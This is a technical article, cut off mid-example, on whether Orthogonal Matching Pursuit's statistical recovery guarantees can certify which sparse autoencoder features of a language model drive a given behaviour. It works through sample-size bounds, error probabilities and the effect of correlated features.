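# Can Orthogonal Matching Pursuit guarantees certify which internal features drive a model's behaviour?

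## Selecting features by greedy regression

Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP) is an algorithm that selects a few explanatory variables from many. It is greedy, meaning that at each step it adds the variable most correlated with what the earlier picks left unexplained, and it never drops a pick. Pati and colleagues published it in 1993 as a variant of matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang described in the same year. Later theorems give conditions under which OMP finds the right variables with high probability. In *Variable Selection in High-Dimension with Random Designs and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Joseph (2013) proved such results for randomly drawn data, including cases where the variables outside the right set have small effects instead of none.

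Interpretability research, which studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, faces a similar selection problem. A language model can contain hundreds of thousands of candidate internal variables, and a researcher studying one behaviour, such as answering a factual question wrongly, wants to find the few that matter for it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly when they rest on incomplete understanding. A theorem that gave an error probability for the selected list would therefore be useful, provided its assumptions fit how the list was produced.

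### From activations to a regression

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. A feature is a candidate internal variable of the network with one value per input. The simplest candidate is a neuron, a single coordinate of the activation, but one neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts, which makes it hard to interpret.

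Many researchers therefore take their features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, give the standard form. For an activation h with d coordinates, the encoder computes m non-negative numbers, with m usually much larger than d, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

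z = φ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + W_dec z

Here φ keeps the outputs nonnegative. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², while a penalty λ‖z‖₁ on the sum of the entries of z pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of z is the activation value of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's decoder direction.

Anyone can now obtain such features without training an SAE, because *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses an earlier release with a pool of 425,984 latents, 16,384 at each of 26 layers.

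To pose selection as a regression, the researcher runs the model on n inputs and builds a table X, the design matrix. Each row is an input, each of the p columns is a feature, and each cell holds the feature's value on that input. A second list of n numbers, Y, records the behaviour. It is often a difference of logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, use the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" for a model judging factual statements. The sign shows which answer the model prefers and the size shows how strongly. The regression model is then

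Y = Xβ + ε

where β holds one coefficient per feature and ε is whatever the weighted sum of features misses.

When p exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors can fit the same data perfectly, so the data alone do not determine β. The usual remedy is to assume sparsity, which means that only k of the p coefficients are large, with k much smaller than p. The aim is then to recover the influential set S, which contains the positions of those k coefficients.

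In a textbook regression, the noise term ε is measurement error, independent of X. A network run in the ordinary way gives the same logits whenever it is given the same input, so there is effectively no measurement error. Instead, ε contains everything the table leaves out: nonlinear effects, features at other layers, and the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. These all depend on the same input that determines the row of X, so the independence assumption is doubtful here.

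Nourbakhsh and colleagues built a large table of this kind. Their inputs are multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, and their columns are Gemma Scope 2 latents. A latent can be active at many tokens of a question, so they record its maximum over the span. One of their measures of behaviour is the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. They fitted the margin with ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients. For yes-or-no targets such as right versus wrong, they used an L1 penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. OMP could run on the same table. However, the rows come in clusters because the 1.47 million prompt instances include the same questions under three templates and several answer orders, and this matters for any theorem that assumes independent rows.

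### The algorithm and a worked example

Joseph's version of OMP takes X, Y and a threshold τ. In practice the user first standardises each column to mean 0 and length √n. The steps are:

1. Set the residual R equal to Y, with no columns selected.
2. For every unselected column X_j, compute Z_j = X_jᵀR / ‖R‖.
3. If the largest |Z_j| exceeds τ, add that column to the selected set. Otherwise stop.
4. Refit Y by least squares on all the selected columns together, let R be what this fit leaves over, and return to step 2.

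With Y centred, Z_j is √n times the correlation between the column and the residual. The threshold has to exceed the values that arise by chance. For a column unrelated to the residual, Z_j is roughly standard normal, and the largest of p such values is usually below √(2 log p). For p = 16,384 that is about 4.4, so with 1,000 inputs a feature needs a correlation of about 0.14 with the residual to be selected. Joseph divides by ‖R‖ in step 2, but other analyses stop when the undivided products fall below a fixed threshold, or when the residual is small enough.

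The refit in step 4 is what makes the pursuit orthogonal. After it, the residual has zero correlation with every selected column, so OMP cannot pick the same column twice. Plain matching pursuit subtracts only the contribution of the latest pick and may have to come back to an earlier one. (Naming is loose here. Kakade, in *Feature Selection*, a set of lecture notes, uses the name OMP for a costlier rule that refits all the weights for each candidate before choosing among them.)

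An example with three features shows why the residual is useful. Let x1 and x2 be independent with variance 1. Let x3 = 0.9·x1 + 0.44·z be a noisy copy of x1, where z is independent noise with variance 1. Then x3 also has variance 1, and its correlation with x1 is 0.9. The behaviour is Y = x1 + 0.5·x2, which has variance 1.25. The feature x3 does not contribute to Y.

| Feature | Correlation with Y | Correlation with the residual after OMP picks x1 |
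|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.45 | 1 |
| x3 | 0.80 | 0 |

Ranking features one at a time and keeping the top two selects x1 and x3. x3 adds nothing to x1, so the pair leaves a fifth of the variance of Y unexplained. OMP also takes x1 first. Least squares gives it the coefficient 1, which leaves a residual of 0.5·x2. This residual is uncorrelated with x3, because all of x3's correlation with Y came through x1. OMP then takes x2, which reduces the residual to zero.

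The result holds under some noise. If we add an independent error with standard deviation 0.5 to Y and use 100 inputs, the second-round statistic for x2 is about 7, while the statistic for x3 varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.44, because only the part of x3 that differs from x1 can still correlate with the residual.

Noisy copies are a realistic concern for SAE latents, since Barez and colleagues list duplicated features among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders. The statistical problem is older. In *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, Fan and Lv (2008) proposed ranking variables one at a time to reduce a huge pool. They noted a weakness of their method, which is that an unimportant variable that correlates with a strong one can outrank a weaker variable that matters.

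They also pointed out the reverse failure, where a variable matters but is uncorrelated with Y on its own. In one simulation with 1,000 variables, only four had nonzero coefficients, and the one with the largest coefficient was uncorrelated with Y. Ranking did not recover all four in any of 200 simulated datasets at sample sizes of 20, 50 or 70. A repeated version, which screens the residuals after each round of selection, recovered them every time. It adds variables in batches, and Fan and Lv note that with batches of one it becomes a form of matching pursuit.

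OMP is unnecessary if the columns are uncorrelated, because Kakade shows that ranking by correlation then gives the same answer as searching for the best subset of a given size. Correlated features are the reason to use OMP, but they can also make it select the wrong feature. Suppose the pool also contains x4 = 0.76·x1 + 0.57·x2 plus a little independent noise. Its correlation with Y is 0.93, higher than that of x1, so OMP picks x4 first and keeps it. Any guarantee must therefore include a condition that rules out such features.

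### Two error probabilities

OMP returns a set Ŝ and makes an error when Ŝ differs from S. The probability of an error depends on the table X and the unknown β, and Joseph distinguishes two ways of summarising it as one number. Both consider every β in a class C, such as all vectors with k non-zero entries of at least a given size.

The worst case for a given table is

P_err,X = sup over β in C of P(Ŝ ≠ S | X)

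where only the noise is random. If this number is small, the table in hand works for every coefficient vector in the class. The averaged version is

P_err = sup over β in C of E_X[ P(Ŝ ≠ S | X) ]

where the expectation E_X runs over the random draw of the inputs. The supremum now stands outside the average: fix any β, draw a fresh table, and OMP will probably succeed.

Taking the worst case over coefficient vectors before averaging over tables can give a much larger error than averaging first. Suppose the draw produces one of 100 equally likely tables, the class holds 100 coefficient vectors, and table t makes OMP fail on vector t and no other. Every table then has a worst-case error of 1, because OMP fails on one of the vectors. The error for any given vector, averaged over the tables, is 1 in 100.

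The averaged guarantee requires far fewer inputs than the worst-case one. When the entries of X are independent Gaussians, the number of inputs must grow like k² log p to meet the common sufficient condition for worst-case recovery, which is that no two columns correlate too strongly. Joseph's theorems for the averaged error need growth of only k log p, which is smaller by a factor of fifty, ignoring constants, when there are fifty influential features.

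An interpretability researcher usually has one table and has already computed it. A small P_err doesn't rule out an error on that table because, like a confidence level, it describes the procedure over repeated draws. It also applies only to a β fixed before the draw. If someone browses the stored activations, notices a pattern and then defines the behaviour to match, β depends on X and the averaged bound no longer covers the result. Studying several behaviours on one table is less of a problem if the researcher chose them in advance, since for m behaviours the chance of at least one error is at most m times P_err.

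### Three designs that share the algorithm

The rows in an OMP regression don't have to be inputs. Interpretability papers set up at least three different regressions that OMP can be run on, and each can be used to answer a different question.

| Design | A row is | A column is | Y is | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed features | an input | a feature's value on each input | the behaviour on each input | Which features predict the behaviour across inputs? |
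| Random ablations | a run of the model with a random subset of components switched off | a marker of whether one component is off | the behaviour in each run | Which components change the behaviour when removed? |
| Directions in one activation | a coordinate of the activation vector | a direction from a dictionary | the activation itself | Which directions add up to this activation? |

A feature predicts a behaviour if knowing its value on an input improves the estimate of that behaviour. It causes the behaviour if changing its value inside the running model changes the behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues found that the SAE features most aligned with a truth-detecting classifier were often not the ones whose removal changed the model's answers.

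In the ablation design, each row of the table records an intervention on the model. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, switch off random subsets of a network's components, record the output on one example each time, and regress the output on which components were on or off. Each coefficient estimates how removing that component would change the output on that example. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, do the same for attention heads (the units that move information between token positions), with accuracy on a task as Y. They solve the regression with the Lasso, which is least squares with an L1 penalty, and treat interactions between heads as noise. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) applies the Lasso to 200 random masks over 1,152 heads and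 describes the additive model as only "a ranking heuristic". None of the three papers uses OMP, though it could replace the Lasso.

The third regression fits the activation itself, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z holds the sparse coefficients, so it does not involve behaviour. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) runs OMP this way on a single target vector, with distractor concepts as the dictionary, and keeps the final residual, which is orthogonal to every selected distractor. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds plain matching pursuit into the encoder of an SAE, so that a fixed number of greedy steps produces the latents. Success here means that the chosen directions compose the activation, but later layers may not use all of them.

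The designs also differ in how well they fit a theorem about random tables. In the ablation design, the researcher draws the masks, so the distribution of X is known exactly and the columns can be made independent. With observed features, the researcher chooses the inputs, but the network and the SAE determine how the columns correlate. Decomposing one activation involves no random draw of rows, because the dictionary is fixed and the coordinates of a vector are not a sample from any population. The natural error measure in that case is the worst-case error for a given X, which requires stronger conditions on the dictionary.

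### What a certificate would need

A certificate here is a statement about the selected set with a stated error probability, resting on assumptions that can be checked. The strongest statement OMP could support is Ŝ = S, but it is often enough to know that every selected feature belongs to S and that any features in S that OMP missed have small coefficients. The error probability has to be a number for the actual n and p, since a proof that errors vanish as n goes to infinity does not help a researcher with 4,000 prompts. The researcher must also be able to test the assumptions on the data or enforce them when sampling it. This is easier for assumptions about X than for those about β and ε, which nobody observes, although Joseph's theorems require only an upper bound on k, not its exact value.

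*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) selects features with knockoffs instead of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit. Knockoffs are artificial columns that imitate the correlations of the real ones but are related to Y only through those correlations. A real feature counts as a discovery only if it scores higher than its knockoff by a wide enough margin. On 4,096 film-review sentences and a small model, Pythia-70M, the method selected 129 latents with a false discovery rate of at most 0.1, meaning that the expected share of false discoveries among those selected is at most a tenth.

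The assumptions behind the guarantee are less secure. Enkhbayar first cut the pool from 32,768 latents to the 512 most active, and the guarantee covers only those. The knockoffs come from a Gaussian model of the latents, but the latent with the third-highest score in the paper is active on 5 per cent of inputs. A variable that equals zero 95 per cent of the time is not Gaussian, so the stated rate of 0.1 is an approximation of unknown quality. Y in that study is also the sentence's sentiment label, not anything the model did. Even with a perfect model of the latents, the method would certify only which latents carry information about a review's sentiment, and a latent can do that without affecting the model's output.

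## The guarantee for exactly sparse behaviour and random inputs

OMP's guarantee is strongest when a behaviour depends on exactly k features plus independent noise, and all features vary independently across inputs. Language models meet neither assumption, but the case is simple enough that we can calculate how many inputs a certificate would require. Joseph covers this case in Theorem 1 and treats correlated columns and small non-zero coefficients in separate results.

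### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

Let S₀ be the set of the k features with non-zero coefficients. The theorem assumes the following:

- The entries of X are independent of one another and sub-Gaussian with mean 0 and scale 1. This means that E[exp(tx)] ≤ exp(t²/2) for every number t, so the tails are about as thin as those of a standard normal variable.
- The noise ε is independent of X, and its entries are independent and sub-Gaussian with scale σ.
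- With high probability, the eigenvalues of X_S₀ᵀX_S₀/n lie between two positive numbers λ_min and λ_max, where X_S₀ is the table cut down to the true columns. A small λ_min means that some true column is nearly a combination of the others. With high probability, ‖ε‖²/n is also at most σ²λ for some constant λ.

Standard normal entries satisfy the scale condition, as do fair coin flips between −1 and 1. SAE latents fit it less well. A variable with variance 1 can satisfy it only if its distribution has no skew, and a latent that is zero on most inputs is strongly skewed, so the user would have to scale it down. A latent that is active on 5 per cent of inputs, always at the same value, ends up with a variance of about 0.31. λ_min is then at most about 0.31, so the factor of 1/λ_min³ in the required sample size is at least about 33.

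The user picks a number a > 0, which controls the error probability, and runs OMP with the threshold

τ = √(2(1 + a) log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. The user also needs an upper bound k̄ on k, and picks a tolerance α for the average squared coefficient of the features that OMP misses. The number of inputs is then

n = ξ k̄ τ²

ξ = max{ (1 + δ) r₁ , σ² r₂² f(δ) / (k̄α) }

with r₁ = max{λ_max, λ} / λ_min³, r₂ = 1/√λ_min + √r₁ and f(δ) = 1 / (1 − 1/√(1 + δ))². Here δ is any positive number, and the user can choose it to make n as small as possible. In large, well-behaved problems r₁ is close to 1 and r₂ is close to 2.

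Write F for the features in S₀ that OMP fails to select. The theorem guarantees that

Ŝ ⊆ S₀ and Σ_{j∈F} β_j² ≤ α|F|

except with probability at most

p_err = P(E_cond) + 2(k + 1)/p^a + 2k/p^(1+a)

where E_cond is the event that the eigenvalue or noise bound fails. In words, OMP selects no false features, and the features it misses are weak on average. If every non-zero coefficient is larger than √α in absolute value, OMP cannot have missed any, because their squares would add up to more than α|F|. In that case Ŝ = S₀.

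The theorem also covers a behaviour that depends on none of the features. OMP then returns the empty set with probability at least 1 − 2/p^a. This is useful in interpretability because researchers often don't know whether any feature in the pool is relevant.

Two quantities determine the cost. For exact recovery, the number of inputs has the form

n = max{ b₁k̄ , b₂/β_min² } log p

where b₁ and b₂ don't depend on k̄ or on β_min, the smallest non-zero coefficient in absolute value. Halving the smallest coefficient can therefore quadruple the sample. A cautious upper bound k̄ is also expensive, since n grows in proportion to it.

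### Why averaging over inputs saves a factor of k

Suppose there is no noise and the k true features all have coefficients of size b, some positive and some negative. If the columns have variance 1, the average product of a true column with Y is close to b in absolute value. OMP picks a true column as long as no wrong column has a larger average product with Y in absolute value.

A wrong column is unrelated to Y, but in a finite sample it correlates slightly with each true column by chance, typically by about 1/√n. Its product with Y is the sum of these k correlations, each multiplied by b or −b. If the coefficients were fixed before the inputs were drawn, the k terms have random signs and partly cancel. The sum then has a typical size of b√(k/n), and the largest sum among p columns is about b√(2k log p / n). This is below b when n exceeds 2k log p.

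Now suppose that someone looks at the table first and then chooses the coefficients to make OMP fail. They take a wrong column, make the features most correlated with it the true ones, and give each coefficient the sign of its correlation. Nothing cancels. If μ is the coherence, the wrong column can score as much as kbμ. The true columns also interfere with one another, so a true column may score only b − (k − 1)bμ. OMP is safe in every such case if

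μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Cai and Wang (2011), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Sparse Signal Recovery With Noise*, report that this condition is sharp: no weaker limit on coherence would guarantee recovery of every k-sparse vector. The coherence of a random table is about √(4 log p / n), according to a bound in Tropp and Gilbert (2005), *Signal Recovery from Random Measurements via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*. Getting it below 1/(2k − 1) therefore takes on the order of k² log p inputs.

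Better proofs would not remove the difference. Tropp and Gilbert note that with on the order of k log p random measurements, OMP recovers any given sparse vector with high probability, but also with high probability there are some sparse vectors it fails to recover.

Replacing coherence with a finer measure, the isometry constant, still leaves a k² in the number of inputs required. The isometry constant δ_k is the smallest c for which ‖Xv‖²/n stays within a factor 1 ± c of ‖v‖² for every vector v with at most k non-zero entries. *A remark on the Restricted Isometry Property in Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Mo and Shen, 2012) proves that OMP recovers every k-sparse vector in k steps if δ_{k+1} < 1/(√k + 1). It also constructs tables with δ_{k+1} only slightly above this limit for which OMP fails on some k-sparse vector. The isometry constant of a random table shrinks roughly like √(k log(p/k)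 / n), so getting it below 1/√k takes order k² inputs, up to the logarithm.

*Sparse Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit under RIP* (Zhang, 2010) gives a worst-case guarantee that OMP can estimate every k-sparse vector from only order k log p random inputs, with a small total error in the coefficients. The selected set can include some wrong features even when the total error is small, so this result would not certify a list of features.

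### The proof

OMP is hard to analyse because each residual depends on the columns selected so far. Once a wrong column has been selected, the residual is no longer independent of the columns it is compared with next. Tropp and Gilbert found a way around this for noiseless data, and Joseph extends it to noisy data.

The argument uses a hypothetical run of OMP on only the k true columns, with the same Y and threshold. This run stops after at most k steps and produces residuals R̃₀, R̃₁ and so on. Nobody could carry it out in practice, since it requires knowing S₀, but it is mathematically well defined. Its residuals depend only on the true columns and the noise, so they are independent of all the wrong columns.

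This independence makes the chance correlations easy to bound. Fix one wrong column X_j and one residual from the imagined run. Given the residual, X_jᵀR̃/‖R̃‖ is a weighted sum of independent sub-Gaussian entries whose squared weights add up to 1, so it is sub-Gaussian with scale 1. The probability that it exceeds τ in absolute value is at most

2 exp(−τ²/2) = 2/p^(1+a)

There are at most p wrong columns and k + 1 residuals. Adding up the probabilities gives 2(k + 1)/p^a, the main term in the error bound.

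The real and imagined runs both start from the residual Y. As long as the real run picks only true columns, its picks and residuals match those of the imagined run. The first time the real run picks a wrong column, the residuals still agree, so that column must also exceed τ against a residual of the imagined run. The previous calculation bounds the probability of this. If it doesn't happen, the two runs return the same set.

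It remains to bound what the imagined run leaves undetected. Suppose it stops with the set F unselected, so that no column in F has a statistic above τ. If F contained large coefficients, the residual would still contain their contribution, and at least one column in F would correlate with it strongly. Joseph's Lemma 8 makes this precise:

(1 − τ√(r₁k/n)) ‖β_F‖ ≤ r₂ σ τ √(|F|/n)

When n is at least (1 + δ)r₁k̄τ², the bracket on the left is at least 1 − 1/√(1 + δ), which is positive. Dividing by it and squaring gives

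‖β_F‖² ≤ σ² r₂² f(δ) τ² |F| / n

and the other term in ξ makes n large enough for the right-hand side to be at most α|F|. The lemma also requires that a least-squares fit on all the true columns put every coefficient within στ/√(nλ_min) of its true value. This fails with probability at most 2k/p^(1+a), which accounts for the last term in p_err.

A rough calculation shows where the two parts of the sample size come from. With k undetected coefficients of size b, a true column's statistic is about √n·b / √(kb² + σ²). It exceeds τ when

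n > τ² (k + σ²/b²)

The k arises because the other true features act as noise until OMP selects them, and σ²/b² comes from the noise itself.

The proof uses the independence of ε from X both in the bound on chance correlations and in the least-squares fit. In a network, ε may well correlate with a wrong column. OMP would then be systematically biased towards selecting that column, and more inputs would not remove the bias.

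*Support Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit in the Presence of Noise* (Wang, 2015) gives an idea of how much stronger the signal must be without the assumption. Its analysis covers every k-sparse vector and assumes no distribution for the error. Exact recovery then requires the signal to have more than k times the energy of the error, so ten features would have to account for over 90 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. With independent noise, Joseph's result can work when they account for 20 per cent.

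### Thresholds for OMP and the Lasso

Tropp and Gilbert proved their theorem for noiseless Gaussian measurements. For any δ below 0.36, OMP recovers a fixed k-sparse vector with probability above 1 − 2δ if n is at least Kk log(p/δ). This δ is unrelated to the one in Joseph's theorem. The constant K is at most 20 and can be reduced to about 4 when k is large, which gives the figure 4k log p.

In this noiseless setting, the user can check whether OMP has found the correct set. If n is at least 2k and the residual is exactly zero after k steps, the selected set is correct with probability one. If the residual isn't zero, OMP has failed. This check can't be used for a network's behaviour, because a linear fit on a few features always leaves a nonzero residual.

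Experiments suggested that the constant 4 was too large. With 1,024 variables, ten of them non-zero, Tropp and Gilbert needed 140 measurements, almost exactly 2k log p, to succeed in at least 99 per cent of 1,000 trials.

Fletcher and Rangan (2011), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, proved that 2k log(p − k) is enough in the limit. The earlier proof treats the k steps as separate chances for each wrong column to exceed the threshold. But the residual changes gradually, so a column that is below the threshold at one step is likely to stay below it at the next. Fletcher and Rangan show that the successive statistics of a wrong column follow a rescaled Brownian motion, and that a wrong column is hardly more likely to exceed the threshold over all k steps than in a single step. Joseph remarks that the same argument would tighten the error probability in the finite-sample theorems, which still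 contain the factor k + 1.

Their result requires both k and the signal-to-noise ratio to go to infinity. At finite sizes, the formula gives roughly the number of inputs at which OMP begins to work, and the error rate can still be high. In simulations with 100 variables and the number of inputs set by the formula, the error rate was 3 to 5 per cent without noise for most values of k, and 15 to 20 per cent with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100.

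The simulations also show that equal coefficients are a hard case for OMP. With 20 non-zero coefficients of equal size and no noise, OMP needed about 136 inputs to reach an error rate of about 3 per cent. When the squared coefficients varied by a factor of up to 100, about 75 inputs were enough. OMP finds the large coefficients early, and once they are in the fit they no longer mask the small ones.

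Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, proved that with independent Gaussian inputs the Lasso's success probability tends to one when n is above 2k log(p − k) + k + 1 by any fixed proportion, provided the coefficients are not too small. The probability tends to zero when n is below this threshold by any fixed proportion. OMP therefore needs no more inputs than the Lasso in this setting, at least when the signal is strong. These results leave open whether OMP could succeed with fewer, because Fletcher and Rangan's condition is only a sufficient one.

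### A pool of 16,384 features

Suppose a researcher has an SAE with 16,384 latents at one layer and expects at most ten of them to matter for a behaviour. The logarithm of p is 9.70. If the latents were independent Gaussian variables, the results would give the following numbers of inputs:

| Result | Number of inputs | Noise | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher and Rangan, 2k log(p − k) | 194 | negligible next to the signal | tends to 0, no value at this size |
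| Wainwright, Lasso, 2k log(p − k) + k + 1 | 205 | present | tends to 0, no value at this size |
| Tropp and Gilbert, 4k log p | 388 | none | no value at this size |
| Tropp and Gilbert with K = 20 | 3,000 | none | 0.01 |
| Joseph, Corollary 5 with a = 1 | 39,400 | present, coefficients above 0.16σ | 0.0003 |

Only the last two rows could support a certificate, because only they give an error probability for this n and p. Corollary 5 is a version of Joseph's result for Gaussian columns, with every constant written out. For independent columns and exact sparsity, it requires n ≥ 32r₂²(1 + a)k̄ log p. Because r₂ depends weakly on n, the condition has to be solved for n by trial. At n = 39,400, r₂ = 2.52.

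At that sample size, OMP recovers all ten features if each coefficient exceeds σ/(2√k), or 0.158σ. If some coefficients are smaller, OMP still selects no false features and finds every feature with a coefficient above 0.5σ. The guarantee covers fairly weak effects, because ten features at the 0.158σ limit together explain only a fifth of the behaviour's variance.

Stronger effects require far fewer inputs. The user can choose α and δ freely in Joseph's Theorem 4, from which the corollary follows. Setting δ = 0.5 reduces the requirement to about 2,600 inputs, provided that every coefficient exceeds 2.2σ. Ten such features would explain about 98 per cent of the variance. A sample of 4,096 sentences, the size Enkhbayar used, would then be large enough, but it is far smaller than the corollary requires for faint effects.

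Pool size matters much less. Expanding the pool from one layer to all 26 layers in the earlier Gemma release (425,984 latents) raises the corollary's requirement from 39,400 to about 52,000.

Without noise, the worst-case guarantee at k = 10 requires the coherence to be below 1/19. The largest correlation among the 134 million pairs of columns is about √(4 log p / n), which falls below 1/19 at roughly 14,000 inputs. Meeting the condition with probability 0.99 takes about 17,000 inputs. The fair comparison is with Tropp and Gilbert's 3,000, which also assumes no noise. Averaging over inputs therefore already reduces the number of inputs needed from 17,000 to 3,000, a factor of more than five.

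With noise the picture is different. Corollary 5 asks for 39,400 inputs, nearly three times as many as the noiseless worst-case condition. Part of the gap is simply the cost of noise, which also raises the worst-case requirement. In the scaling used here, Cai and Wang's theorem for Gaussian noise requires each non-zero coefficient to be at least

2στ / (√n (1 − (2k − 1)μ))

in absolute value. Setting this equal to Joseph's limit of σ/(2√k), with a = 1 and a typical coherence, gives a comparison on equal terms:

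| k | Smallest coefficient | Averaged guarantee, with noise (Joseph) | Worst-case guarantee, with noise (Cai and Wang) | Worst-case condition, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22σ | 22,700 | 12,500 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 0.16σ | 39,400 | 38,900 | 14,000 |
| 20 | 0.11σ | 70,900 | 126,000 | 59,000 |
| 50 | 0.07σ | 161,000 | 629,000 | 380,000 |

For faint effects, Joseph's averaged guarantee has no advantage at ten features (k = 10). The worst-case theorem needs about the same number of inputs and holds for every coefficient vector at once, including one chosen after looking at the table. Joseph's bound compares better as k grows, and at 50 features it needs about a quarter as many inputs as the worst-case theorem. It also needs fewer at k = 10 when the effects are strong, with about 2,600 inputs for coefficients above 2.2σ, compared with about 15,400 for the worst-case theorem.

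Loose bounds in the proof probably account for much of the corollary's 39,400 inputs. The rough condition n > τ²(k + σ²/b²) gives about 1,900 inputs for ten coefficients of 0.158σ, a twentieth of that figure. OMP may well succeed with a few thousand inputs in this setting, and a simulation could show how often, but the theorem gives no error probability for a sample of that size.

### One behaviour or many

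The error probability of 0.0003 applies to one behaviour fixed before the draw, and it adds up when several behaviours are studied on the same activations. For 100 behaviours, the chance of at least one wrong set is at most 3.3 per cent. For 1,000 behaviours, the bound is 33 per cent, which is too weak to be useful.

A modest increase in n fixes this. The main error term shrinks like 1/p^a, while n grows only in proportion to 1 + a. To cover M behaviours, a has to rise by log M / log p, which is 0.71 for 1,000 behaviours and 16,384 features. Joseph's Gaussian bound also contains a term 4/p that doesn't depend on a. This term comes from the bounds on the eigenvalues and on the length of the noise, and loosening those bounds slightly reduces it to 4/p². With both changes, about 54,000 inputs are enough for all 1,000 behaviours, and the chance of any error among them is below 1 in 10,000. Tropp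 and Gilbert similarly show that, without noise, one random set of measurements can be used to recover every signal in a collection whose size grows as a power of p.

By the same arithmetic, the guarantee needs many more samples if we choose the behaviour after seeing the data, because it then has to cover every possible set of k features. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of ten features out of 16,384, and in general the number of sets grows almost like p^k. The exponent a therefore has to grow in proportion to k, which brings the sample size back to order k² log p.

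A researcher can look for interesting behaviours in one half of the inputs and run OMP only on the other half. The coefficients then don't depend on the table OMP runs on, however long the search was. Joseph suggests a similar split to keep the rows independent. The theorem assumes that the columns have mean zero, but subtracting a mean estimated from the same rows makes the rows depend on one another, so the mean is estimated on one half and OMP is run on the other.

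If the researcher can name the candidate behaviours in advance, listing them requires fewer inputs than splitting. A list of 1,000 behaviours adds less than 40 per cent to the number of inputs, while splitting doubles it.

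## Correlated features and whether the conditions can be checked

Features rarely vary independently across inputs. For example, a latent for French text and a latent for French place names tend to fire (take a non-zero value) on the same inputs. Joseph's Theorem 4 extends the guarantee to correlated features if each row of the table is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. When every feature has variance 1, the entries of Σ are the correlations between features over the population of inputs, not just the sample.

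### The conditions on Σ

For exactly sparse behaviour, Joseph needs two conditions, and both must hold for every set T of k features. The first is that the eigenvalues of Σ_TT, the correlation matrix of the features in T, lie between two positive numbers s_min and s_max. This rules out sets in which one feature is nearly a weighted sum of the others. The second is the irrepresentable condition:

‖Σ_TT⁻¹ Σ_Tj‖₁ ≤ ω < 1 for every feature j outside T

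The vector Σ_TT⁻¹ Σ_Tj holds the coefficients that a regression of feature j on the features in T would give with unlimited data, and ‖·‖₁ adds up their absolute values. A large sum means that the features in T can imitate feature j well. (A third condition limits the small coefficients, and it matters only when the behaviour is not exactly sparse.)

A simpler requirement implies both. If the coherence, the largest absolute correlation between two different features, satisfies

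γ(Σ) ≤ ω₀/(2k), with ω₀ below 1

then the conditions hold with s_min = 1 − ω₀/2, s_max = 1 + ω₀/2 and ω = ω₀. For ten influential features, every pair of features in the pool must therefore have a correlation below 0.05.

The worst-case limit for a fixed table, 1/(2k − 1), is almost the same at k = 10, where it equals 0.053. Averaging over inputs reduces the harm from chance correlations, but it does almost nothing to reduce the harm from real ones when coherence is the test.

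Correlation also raises the number of inputs. A wrong column can be written as X_j = X_S a_j + Z_j, where X_S a_j is the part that the influential features imitate and Z_j is the rest. For Gaussian features, Z_j is independent of X_S. Let M be the largest statistic among the influential features at some step of the hypothetical run that uses only those features. The statistic of the wrong column is then at most

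ωM + τ

where τ bounds the chance contribution of Z_j, as in the independent case. Joseph raises the threshold to τ/(1 − ω). If M exceeds this threshold, ωM + τ is smaller than M, so OMP picks an influential feature. If M is below it, ωM + τ is below it too, and OMP stops. Either way OMP does not select the wrong column.

The statistic of an influential feature grows like √n, so raising the threshold by a factor of 1/(1 − ω) multiplies the number of inputs required by 1/(1 − ω)². The next table applies Corollary 5 to the earlier example of 16,384 features, ten of which are influential and have coefficients above 0.158σ.

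| ω | Coherence at most | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39,400 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 63,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 184,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 7.1 million |

The last row is 180 times the first, not 100 times, because the eigenvalue bounds also weaken as the coherence rises.

Similarly, for fixed tables, Cai and Wang's limit on the smallest coefficient contains the factor 1/(1 − (2k − 1)μ), which is about 4 with ten features and a coherence μ of 0.04. In *Tight Recovery Guarantees for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit Under Gaussian Noise*, Amiraz, Krauthgamer and Nadler (2019) sharpen this limit slightly. They also construct tables and coefficient vectors for which OMP almost always fails when the signal is a little weaker than the sharper limit, so a better proof could not remove much of the penalty in the worst case.

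### A failure that more data does not repair

Let x1 and x2 be independent with variance 1, and let

x3 = 0.7·x1 + 0.7·x2 + e

where e is independent noise with variance 0.02, so that x3 also has variance 1. The behaviour is Y = x1 + x2. The influential set is {x1, x2}, and regressing x3 on it gives the coefficients 0.7 and 0.7. Their sum is 1.4, which violates the irrepresentable condition.

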